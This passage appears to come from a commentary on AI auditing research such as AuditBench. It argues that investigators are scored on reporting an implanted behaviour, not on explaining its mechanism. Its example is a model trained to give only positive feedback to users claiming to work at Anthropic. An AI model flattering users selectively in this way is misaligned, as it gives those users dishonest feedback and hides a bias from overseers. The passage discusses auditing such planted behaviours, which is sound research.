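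Neither study tests whether researchers can find a mechanism. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. An investigator succeeds by reporting this behaviour, even if she doesn't know whether the model keeps an internal record of the user's employer that controls its tone, or reacts separately to many phrases that such users tend to write. Knowing which would help her predict how the model treats former employees. Nobody could grade her account of the mechanism, because Sheshadri and colleagues chose the behaviour but not the mechanism that training produced.
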